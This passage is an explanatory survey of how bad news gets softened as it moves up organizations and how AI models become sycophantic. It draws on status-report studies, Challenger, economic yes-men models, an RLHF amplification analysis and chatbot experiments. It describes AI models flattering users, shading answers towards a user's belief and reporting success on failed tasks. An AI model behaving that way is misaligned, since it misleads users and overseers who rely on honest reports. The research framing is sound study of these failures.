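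This suggests that subordinates often don't know what their superiors need. Barndt argues that this is especially common in projects, where people rarely see the whole plan and have no fixed form for reporting. An engineer who hasn't heard about the promise to the customer may regard eleven failed tests as routine. Telling the engineer about the promise would help much more than punishment or rewards.

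Losses also compound from one layer to the next. If each layer passes on 72% of the important items it receives, the second superior up hears 52% of them and the third hears 37%. Real organizations may lose less, because superiors can ask questions and hear things from other people, or they may lose more, because the calculation assumes that bad news is no more likely to disappear than good news.

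In *Project Status Reports*, Ambler describes a case in which bad news disappeared as it moved up an organization. Ambler's team reported that its project was in serious trouble. The project manager wrote that the team found the project challenging, and the next manager up wrote that the team enjoyed the challenges it faced. The chief information officer received that last version. Each manager made only a small change to the wording, but in the red, yellow and green colors that many companies use for project status, the report had gone from red to yellow to green.

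### Status reports from software projects

A green report on a failing project may be an honest mistake. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes error, where the project manager misjudges the status, from bias, where the manager slants the report away from what he or she believes. It calls their combined effect distortion. An executive who sees only the final color cannot tell error from bias, and the same problem arises when an AI agent reports success on a task it has failed.

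In 2007, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace estimated that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects were biased, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That implies about 40% of reports were too optimistic, 20% were too pessimistic and 40% were unbiased. According to Keil and colleagues, the work drew on a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and on a sample of 56 project managers. The figures are therefore informed estimates, since nobody compared actual reports with the true state of the projects.

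The gloomy reports matter because a simple wish to please would not produce them. Reporting upward is partly bargaining, so a project manager might exaggerate trouble to get more staff, or to take credit when the project recovers.

Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith surveyed 561 project managers in 2009. Optimistic bias was associated with lower reporting quality, and higher reporting quality was associated with better project performance. Selective reporting depended on the executive's power over the project manager, the manager's trust in the executive and how well the executive communicated. Because all the data came from the project managers' own answers, someone whose project had gone badly might have remembered both the reports and the executive more negatively. That would produce some of these correlations even if reporting had no effect on performance.

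Executives' accounts have the opposite problem, because executives who have lost a lot of money on a project have a strong reason to say that nobody told them it was in trouble. Keil and colleagues describe CONFIRM, a $125 million joint venture to build a reservation system for hotels and rental cars. When it collapsed, senior management said it was surprised and blamed employees for hiding the project's true status. Management may have been right, but it had the same reason to deny knowing.

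The 2014 study by Keil and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They interviewed 95 people connected with nine projects in one American state, including project managers, users, contractors and members of the board that audited the projects and could cut off their funding. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight of them green and one yellow, so they had not picked a set of projects already known to be failing.

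In some of the projects, the researchers found that distrust between project teams and auditors reinforced itself. The teams thought the auditors were unfair and added nothing useful, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and scrutinized the teams more closely, which made the teams more defensive. The threat of lost funding gave the teams good reason to worry, but the way each side interpreted the other's behavior also made the teams' reports worse.

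### Feynman and the shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. By management's estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68.

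The gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates is not enough to show that bad news never reached the top. Feynman offered two explanations. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, in which case they could have known the engineers' figures. Or they may have sincerely believed their own number, which would point to a serious failure of communication. Even then, engineers might have given their estimates and managers might have ignored them.

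The engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman reported that engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Management's figure was 1 in 100,000. The thirtyfold difference between the two groups of engineers suggests that people were using different methods and assumptions, aside from what they were willing to tell their bosses.

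The events of the night before the launch are better evidence that information was lost as it passed up through layers of management. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against launching in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first backed them, then reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it. The commission concluded that those who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original recommendation against launching.

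Cases like Challenger and CONFIRM attract investigators because they ended badly. Investigators who look for an ignored warning in a large project will usually find one, since engineers worry about many things that never go wrong. To measure the damage done by silence, researchers would also need to study projects that failed although everyone spoke up and projects that succeeded although people kept quiet, but hardly anyone writes reports about projects that succeeded.

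### Flattered chief executives

Chief executives can receive accurate sales figures and still be flattered about their strategy. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives and their colleagues at American companies. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own judgement and leadership more highly. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies performed poorly, and the poor performance tended to last longer.

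The researchers suggest that flattery makes chief executives overconfident, so they see less need to change course. Causation could also run the other way, because stubborn chief executives may teach subordinates that agreeing is easier. *Why Top Bosses Often Perform Worse Than Middle Managers* (Haughton, 2017) describes a similar pattern in the games industry. In a doctoral thesis, Balazs Szatmari found that high-status project managers tended to deliver less successful projects than those of middle status, and attributed this to colleagues' reluctance to criticize them. Both studies suggest that superiors can lose useful criticism even when nobody hides a particular fact from them.

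### Which causes need a career

An AI assistant has no career to protect, so ambition, fear of retaliation and fear of a bad label can't be its reasons for withholding bad news. It also can't remember how a manager reacted to the last piece of bad news unless its developer gives it memory that lasts between conversations.

Low scores in training can still have some of the effects of punishment without leaving an AI assistant any memory of it. The woman in financial services could explain whose experience had taught her to keep quiet, but an assistant may have learned the same habit with no such experience to remember.

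Employees learn that speaking up is useless when they see managers ignore reports. Ordinary preference training gives an assistant little chance to learn this, because raters score each answer as soon as it appears, whether or not a user later acts on it. An assistant might still imitate the resigned employees in its pretraining text, but that would be a learned style of speech.

Learned norms and unclear duty can lead someone to withhold bad news even when they have no career to protect. Summarizing can also lose information at every step, whoever does it, so a chain of AI agents passing reports to one another could change a status from red to green, much as Ambler's managers did.

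People and AI assistants can learn to conform to an evaluator from a pattern of approval alone, and preference training provides that pattern whenever raters favor agreeable answers. The project manager who called a failing project "challenging" may have feared for their career, but could also have learned from experience that mild reports were well received. Field studies can hardly isolate the effect of approval, because an employee's approval and career prospects usually depend on the same boss.

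## Economic models of advisers who conform to their evaluator

Economists can isolate the effect of approval with a model. They assume a worker has no feelings about the boss and gives whatever report earns the best evaluation, then work out what that worker would say.

### Pay for matching the manager's estimate

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models firms in which a worker's pay depends on a manager's judgement rather than a measured result. The economist Robin Hanson gives a simple version of the model in *Why Yes Men*. A manager asks a worker to estimate some number. Harder work produces a more accurate estimate, but the manager can't see the worker's effort, and nobody will ever learn the true number. The manager has only a rough private estimate to compare with the worker's, so pay depends on how close the two are. This rewards effort, because a careful estimate will usually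 be closer to the manager's than a lazy guess.

The problem arises when the worker can also learn something about the manager's estimate. Suppose the engineer's next project is in worse shape, and the manager asks how many weeks late it will be. The engineer's tests point to 10 weeks, with an error variance of 1 (the average squared error, so the figure is typically off by about a week). The manager has a private estimate with an error variance of 4. The engineer hasn't seen it but has overheard a remark that puts it at 2 weeks. The remark reflects the manager's estimate imprecisely, which adds a variance of 5. Assume that the errors are independent and that neither person had any expectation before this evidence (a flat prior).

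1. Without the remark, the engineer's best estimate of the delay is 10. The manager's estimate is as likely to be above the truth as below it, so the engineer's best guess at that is 10 too. The honest report is also the best paid.
2. With the remark, the honest estimate moves slightly, because the manager knows something about the project. As evidence about the delay, the remark has an error variance of 4 + 5 = 9. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives (10 × 1 + 2 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 9.2.
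3. To be paid well, the engineer has to predict the manager's estimate instead of the delay. The tests predict 10, with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, since the manager's own error now counts as well. The remark predicts 2, also with a variance of 5. The two deserve equal weight, so the best prediction is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6.

The engineer reports 6 weeks. Of the four-week shift, 0.8 of a week is a reasonable response to the manager's opinion. The other 3.2 weeks go beyond what the evidence warrants, which matches the definition of sycophancy given for assistants. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes Prendergast's worker as earning a reward when the report is close enough to the manager's estimate. The engineer would still report 6 under that rule, because the probabilities the engineer assigns to the manager's possible estimates are symmetrical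 around 6 and highest at 6.

A manager who understood this and knew what the engineer had overheard could undo the shading by doubling 6 and subtracting 2. But managers rarely know which of their remarks employees have heard. At best, this manager can double the report and subtract their own estimate. This gives the test result plus the noise in the remark, with an error variance of 6 instead of 1. Combining that with the manager's own estimate leaves an error variance of 2.4. If the engineer had reported 9.2, the error variance would have been about 0.84.

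Hanson objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. In the model, that would be self-defeating, because an engineer who knows the manager's number can repeat it without running any tests. Hanson suggests that real bosses do so because most have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

The model also assumes that the truth never comes out. In *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees competing for promotion and find that they become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. Employees are therefore less likely to conform about a shipping date than about strategy, because everyone will know on that date whether the system shipped.

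There is some laboratory evidence that people behave this way. *The Gravitational Pull towards Groupthink* (2012), by the economists Stéphane Robin, Agnieszka Rusinowska and Marie-Claire Villeval, describes an experiment in which managers saw workers' opinions and performance before dividing unequal pay among them. In one version, workers could change their opinions after learning the manager's. In another, they could do the same, but pay was random, so agreeing could not raise it. Comparing the two versions separates conformity for gain from conformity for other reasons. The researchers report that workers conformed to win favor and that managers favored workers who shared their opinions.

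### Why a firm might choose weaker incentives

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Suppose the engineer also dislikes misreporting, and that the discomfort equals the squared distance between the report and 9.2. Pay falls by b times the squared distance between the report and the manager's estimate. The engineer's best report is then (9.2 + 6b) ÷ (1 + b). With strong incentives (b = 3) the engineer reports 6.8, with weaker ones (b = 1) 7.6, and with flat pay (b = 0) 9.2. However, flat pay gives the engineer no financial reason to run the tests. The firm has to choose between a well-researched report that leans towards the manager's estimate and an honest one that may be poorly researched. Prendergast adds that firms with this problem are likely to centralize decisions more.

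Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the outcome does become known and the worker makes an effort because pay is tied to success. Partway through, the worker privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. An early warning lets the manager cancel a failing project, but then nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded, and that outcome was the main evidence of the worker's effort.

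The best contract pays workers who warn early less than those who succeed, but more than those whose projects fail without warning. This reduces the penalty for failure, so the manager must pay more to get the same effort. Levitt and Snyder find that the manager should promise to continue some projects that are expected to lose money, to keep the link between effort and results. They also point out that a worker whose wage does not depend on the announcement has no reason to hide bad news, which may partly explain why firms so often use weak incentives internally.

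Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that suitably designed contracts can secure both effort and honesty in Prendergast's model. For the late project, the engineer could report the test result and the remark separately under one such contract. The firm would calculate the predicted view of 6 and use it only to set pay, then use 9.2 to make the decision. The engineer could not gain by lying about either number. But the firm would have to know how reliable each source was, and the engineer would have to admit listening for the boss's opinion.

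### Sycophancy when agreement earns nothing

In Prendergast's model, agreement is rewarded. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) examines whether an assistant could become sycophantic even if nobody rewarded agreement. Their term "surprise-based verification" means that users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

A user asks an AI model about an uncertain quantity, such as the length of a delay. The user and the company that offers the model start with the same expectation about that quantity. The company advertises the model as very accurate, but it may be less accurate on this topic, and the user can't tell whether it is. A model as accurate as advertised would report its best estimate. For the less accurate model, the company chooses in advance a rule for turning the model's estimate into an answer. The user knows the rule, sees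 the answer and sometimes learns the true value by checking. The company wants the user to end up as confident as possible that the model is as accurate as advertised. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

The company's loss, meaning the confidence it can expect to forfeit, has three parts:

Loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (answer − estimate)²] ÷ 2v

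Here α is the probability that the user checks a given answer, and E is the average over all answers the model might give.

- D(Q‖P) measures how different the spread of the model's answers (Q) is from the spread that the advertised model would produce (P). The company bears this loss even if the user never checks.
- D₀ is the average loss from a check on an honest answer. A less accurate model's honest answers tend to land farther from the truth, so a check tends to expose it even when the company has bent nothing.
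- The last part is the loss from bending an answer away from the model's own estimate. It grows with the square of the distortion, and v is the error variance that the advertised model would have.

If the user checks all answers at the same rate, the second part is the same whatever the company does, and only the other two matter. The first pushes answers further from what the user expected. An accurate model relies on its evidence, so its answers are sometimes far from the user's expectation, while a less accurate model sensibly stays closer to it. Bold answers therefore look like a sign of accuracy, and the company exaggerates. Checking limits the exaggeration but never ends it, because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the loss is proportional to its square.

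In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the advertised model puts 97% of the weight on its own evidence, while the actual model puts only 30% on its own evidence. Suppose the manager expects no delay and the actual model's best estimate is five weeks. By their formula, the best answer for the company is about nine weeks if the manager never checks, six weeks if the manager checks a quarter of all answers, and 5.3 weeks if the manager checks every answer. People may do something similar. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu argue that someone may defy an instruction in order to look competent when only they know how good their information is.

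Now suppose the manager accepts "on schedule" but checks the test log when told of a delay. The company can then avoid checks by moving answers towards what the manager expects. In the numerical example, the probability of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. Because a check is so damaging, the company now aims for a spread of answers in which the weight of very surprising ones, relative to fully expected ones, is about one eleventh of what it was before. The best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates only the most extreme.

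A small move inwards can now benefit the company, because it reduces the chance of a check in proportion to the move, while the loss from bending the answer is again proportional to the square of the move. Cheng and Reshidi prove that, once the advertised accuracy is high enough, this makes the company's best rule sycophantic throughout any given range in which checking rises with surprise. If checking rises only a little and the advertised accuracy is modest, exaggeration can still be the better rule.

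A sensible user might not check surprising answers more than expected ones. In the model, surprising answers are more likely to come from an accurate source, so a user who only wanted the right number should check them less. Checking them more makes sense when acting on them takes more effort or carries more risk. A manager who hears "on schedule" does nothing, but one who hears "ten weeks late" has to call the customer, and will look foolish if the report is wrong.

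The result also depends on the form of the question. Cheng and Reshidi contrast their model with Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model, in which a source names one of two possibilities. Suppose 90% of projects ship on time. When asked "Will it ship on time?", a source that is always right says no for 10% of projects. An honest source that is right 80% of the time says no for 26%, made up of 8% that will be late and 18% that will be on time. To look always right, this source should say yes more often. The same concern for reputation can therefore make a source conform when the manager asks whether a project will be late and exaggerate when the manager asks how late.

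### How training amplifies a bias towards agreement

Unlike Cheng and Reshidi's model, in which a company plans its distortions, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can increase sycophancy without anyone planning it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model. The paper starts from a standard training objective, which favors higher reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

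Take a question that reveals a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training makes the model more sycophantic on that question exactly when

Cov(A, exp(βr)) > 0

where the covariance is over the answers the model would have given before this stage. In words, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers turn up disproportionately often among the answers with the highest rewards. If training pushes only gently, it is enough to compare averages: sycophancy rises when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

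Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency to agree in the assistant. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons and that the assistant agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training. A standard reward model then gives the agreeing reply a reward advantage of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the assistant agrees 27% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 5, and 94% with β = 10.

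Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correcting ones, though. Whether gentle training increases sycophancy depends on the average log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.28, and training reduces sycophancy. A few comparisons in which raters almost always reject flattery can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it.

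If the original model almost never endorses the false belief, training has very little to amplify. Pretraining and the example answers in fine-tuning therefore also influence sycophancy, even where the bias comes from raters.

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken view. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

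This supports the theory's main prediction, but it also means that the reward models favored the correction on most questions. Whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on the mix of questions and on how strongly the reward favors agreement or correction on each. The researchers also instructed the model to agree or to correct, whereas the condition concerns the answers a model would give without such instructions. They do report that one preference-trained model was more sycophantic than its earlier version.

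Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might lean towards agreement, though the evidence on whether raters do so comes mostly from other experiments. Raters may prefer a reply that seems supportive of the user, or they may share the user's mistake and pick the answer that matches their own belief. The researchers conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. This fits Prendergast's model, because the question then contains a hint of the evaluator's own opinion.

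### Conformity without a motive

One objection is that an AI assistant has no salary or reputation at work to protect, so a theory of ambitious employees can't explain its behavior. Du and colleagues argue that human sycophancy is deliberate and self-interested, while AI sycophancy is fundamentally different because it comes from training data, objectives and design.

Ambition in Prendergast's model only ensures that the worker picks the report with the highest expected evaluation. Preference training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common, and it doesn't require the assistant to want a high score. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, only the company has an aim, and Shapira and colleagues' condition would be the same whatever behavior r rewarded. These models require only an evaluation that favors agreeable answers, directly or through uneven checking, and a process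 that optimizes for that evaluation.

The objection still limits how far the comparison extends. Du and colleagues observe that a skilled human flatterer takes the initiative, for example by steering a conversation towards subjects that invite praise. Assistants mostly react to what users have already revealed. Prendergast's worker may waste effort finding out what the boss thinks, but an assistant usually has only the user's hints. If the user gives none, this model predicts that the assistant won't shade its answer, just as the engineer who overheard nothing reported 10. Later trials of hiding the evaluator's view depend on this prediction.

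Du and colleagues also point out that coworkers often witness human flattery and may ridicule it, whereas an assistant usually flatters in private. An employee who flatters therefore faces a restraint that an assistant does not. But an employee can stop flattering as soon as the pay rule changes, while an assistant continues to flatter until its developer retrains it or changes its instructions.

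The argument for weaker incentives also changes. A firm needs incentive pay because workers find effort unpleasant, but nobody has to compensate an assistant for running tests. A developer still faces a trade-off, now between sycophancy and skill, because lowering β would also weaken everything useful that the assistant learns from the reward. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

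Fear can also have effects that none of these models describe. A frightened employee may avoid the manager for a week, or hear about a problem and decide not to look into it. Prendergast's model assumes that someone has already asked for a report, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone would volunteer one.

### Which assumptions fit real training

Prendergast's assumptions fit best when raters judge an answer by their own opinion and never find out whether it was right, as with advice, essays or political questions. They fit badly when a program checks the answer. They also require the hint to be about the evaluator's opinion. If the rater is a stranger who thinks the user is wrong, shifting the answer towards the user's view does not bring it closer to the rater's opinion, though it might still please a rater who values politeness.

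Shapira and colleagues model preference training most directly, but they assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training stops well short of the exact solution. These imperfections could change the size of the effect and sometimes its direction.

Cheng and Reshidi are right that a company sets during training how its assistant will answer, before the assistant sees any particular question. Their assumption that users know this rule is much less plausible. They also assume a pattern of checking without data on how users check. And their model cannot easily explain an assistant that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the model, sycophancy disappears as the assistant's actual accuracy approaches its advertised accuracy, and the two should be about equal on a question like that.

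Uneven checking by raters could have a similar effect, however. If a hurried rater opens the test log only when an assistant says the system isn't ready, the rater will catch every mistaken "not ready" but miss every mistaken "ready". Training would then penalize only the first error, and the assistant would learn to lean towards "ready" even if the rater had no preference for agreement.

Companies might also train assistants to agree because agreement attracts customers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The ordinary assistant already gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers prompted it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only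 marginally significant. Users may like some agreement, but these results give companies little commercial reason to add more.

Participants also seem to have allowed for the slant. Talking to the ordinary assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version had a smaller effect. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users correct for the sycophancy they expect, much as the manager could recover 10 from 6 by knowing what the engineer had overheard. If the assistant is more sycophantic than they are used to, they correct too little. Consistent with this model, the assistant narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users.

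## Experiments on agreeable assistants and the people who rate them

The "Shooting the Messenger" experiments found that people think less of someone who delivers bad news, even when that person had no part in causing it. If raters treat assistants the same way, preference training will penalize an assistant for reporting the eleven failed tests. Researchers have looked for this penalty in experiments with chatbots and in archives of past ratings.

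### Advice from eleven models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven AI models with human advisers. The models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Another model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

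They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That sounds like a ratio, but the gap is in percentage points. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that took a side, and the models averaged 87%. The difference is 48 points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often. A rate 49% higher than the human one would have been only 58%. (The figure of 49 seems to average this result with those from two other collections, 51 and 47.)

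Most answers, human or AI, didn't take a side. The researchers left these out because human annotators could not agree on how to classify them. With these answers included, the preprint's counts show that human advisers openly endorsed the user in 12% of all answers and disapproved in 19%, while the models endorsed the user in about 25% and disapproved in only about 3%. The models differed from people most in how rarely they told users they were wrong, which is closer to withholding bad news than to excessive praise.

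The human advisers were also unusually blunt. They were newspaper-style columnists and writers of popular Reddit comments, who would never have to face the person they were criticizing. A friend might have been gentler, so the gap between assistants and ordinary human advisers is probably smaller than the one measured.

The second collection contained 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree. The top commenter replied that visitors are expected to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They did not report how often the models faulted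 writers whom the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, so some of the 51% could be ordinary error rather than sycophancy.

The third collection contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. Developers therefore seem to have a good deal of control over this behavior.

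### Saving the user's face

The same research group built the ELEPHANT benchmark around "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of ourselves that we want others to accept. They define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face. If a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the assistant replies, "You did what's right for you," the assistant has contradicted the user's claim, so a test that counts agreement with claims would not detect the flattery.

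ELEPHANT therefore also measures whether an answer comforts the user, avoids giving direct advice or accepts a questionable assumption in the question. An assistant could tell the manager plainly that Friday is impossible and still save the manager's face by not mentioning that it was unwise to promise a date before anyone had run the tests. The models preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more than people did on these measures. When the researchers presented the same moral dispute from each side, the models told both parties in 48% of cases that they were not at fault.

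It is debatable whether all of this counts as sycophancy, since comfort can be appropriate. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes an MIT group that distinguishes numerical sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, where its wording flatters and reassures.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people. They asked 804 participants to imagine they had written one of four Reddit posts describing behavior that forum users had condemned but GPT-4o had excused. In one post, the writer had told relatives about a pregnancy at a Christmas gathering at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Half the participants read a reply that approved of the writer's behavior, and half read one that disapproved.

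Participants who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read the disapproving reply, and 1.45 points less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, half of the approval group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the disapproval group.

Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The differences were smaller, at 1.04 points for feeling in the right and 0.49 for willingness to make amends. People are presumably harder to persuade about a quarrel they have already thought about.

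Participants preferred the approving chatbot to the disapproving one. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. Their trust in its competence and integrity was 8 to 9% higher. Few seem to have noticed its slant. In written comments, 7% of those who talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said so of the disapproving one.

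These results are often a poor guide to how people would rate a candid assistant, because the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had deliberately asked for quarrels in which either party might have a point, so this chatbot would also have condemned people who had behaved well. It still lost only about half a point on a seven-point scale. A candid assistant would agree with users who were right, and would presumably lose less.

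Conlon and Schwardmann make the related objection that every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the experiment can't show how either affected people compared with no AI advice. Flattery may have made people more sure of their views, criticism may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered adding neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. If that holds at work, an assistant that summarizes the test log and gives no opinion about Friday may leave the manager nearly as confident as one that says yes.

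Half the replies to the imagined disputes were impersonal, and half sounded like a close friend ("Hey there"). Approval raised moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's honesty and good intentions, by 0.61 points when the wording was impersonal, but made almost no difference when it was friendly. Friendly wording did not reliably change how participants judged their own conduct, so it seems to have let the adviser criticize users without losing their trust or weakening the criticism.

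This fits John and colleagues' finding that recipients dislike a messenger less when they know the messenger means well. But the estimate is imprecise, and the researchers found no reliable effect of this kind on the quality ratings, which are closer to what preference training uses.

### The same words from a person or a machine

To compare AI with human advisers, Cheng and colleagues showed the impersonal replies to another 801 people, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated approving replies higher. The human label also raised their ratings of the reply's quality by 0.64 points and their trust in the writer's morals by 1.09 points. The label had no reliable effect on how much the reply changed their view of the quarrel.

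Users therefore seem to mark down a critical assistant, even though it has no career or grudge. But criticism is different from bad news. The research assistant in John and colleagues' first experiment only read out a number, whereas these advisers judged the participants themselves. None of the chatbot experiments described here was an exact counterpart to that experiment, in which users would rate an assistant that reports an unwelcome fact, such as the eleven failed tests, when they had expressed no opinion for it to contradict.

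People may also listen to an AI differently when they can answer back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while either posing as a person or presenting itself as an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued more, using words like "but" and "however" more often and giving more reasons for their own position. The AI was more persuasive when it presented itself as an AI, since people who argue tend to talk themselves further into their view.

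Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. Participants who were told that the AI was open to persuasion argued with it more, and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. That may be why the label did not affect judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where participants read a single reply.

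If this carries over to work, a manager who would argue with the engineer about Friday might hear the assistant out, but would also be less likely to argue when the assistant was wrong.

### A chatbot that argues back

Unlike the conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart included an ordinary chatbot. According to a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("People Are the Ones Choosing Agreeable AI"; Lee, 2026), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them. They discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings.

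Participants liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

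Some participants who wrote long replies may have been defending their existing views, if Tomaino is right that rebuttals make people produce more reasons for what they already believe. Their feeling of having learned something counts against this, but it doesn't show that they did learn. As Lee notes, the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation.

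Hall and Hart's title asks whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether the human preference for validation makes it do so, and Lee reports that they lean towards the second answer. The experiment partly supports that answer, since people enjoyed validation and the default chatbot had similar effects. But it could not show that the preference produced the default, which might have come from the developer's instructions or from example answers written before any rating began.

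### Slanted advice that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a measurably sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is the main evidence against the fear that flattery always entrenches people. Participants first said which way they were leaning on a decision, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They then talked to an ordinary assistant, talked to a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their final choice. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that decided without talking to an assistant.

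The ordinary assistant's arguments against participants' leanings seem to have changed some minds. The gap between the two sides narrowed in ten of the thirty kinds of decision and widened in one, counting results that were at least marginally significant. For decisions with a correct answer, talking to the assistant also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of favorable arguments from 62% to 77%, and the two sides ended up about as far apart as people who hadn't talked to an assistant. One-sidedness predicted this loss better than flattering language did. An assistant that leaves out the failed tests is therefore likely to do the manager more harm than one that mentions them after a compliment.

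Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mostly through academic mailing lists in economics, psychology and computing, and 82% predicted that the assistant would push the two sides further apart. The respondents had just answered a question about whether the assistant would be sycophantic, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The two experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether users like flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and people preferred approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already favored the user's side with one that did so even more, and people rated the first only 0.07 points higher for usefulness and 0.03 higher for enjoyment. Perhaps ratings rise as an assistant moves from condemning users to supporting them, then level off.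 To test this, researchers would need to vary agreement in small steps on the same questions. The subject matters too, since people probably care more about having wronged a friend than about having picked the wrong investment.

Companies do not seem to be making assistants increasingly flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, some released as recently as 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has not grown or shrunk significantly since 2024.

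### What raters chose

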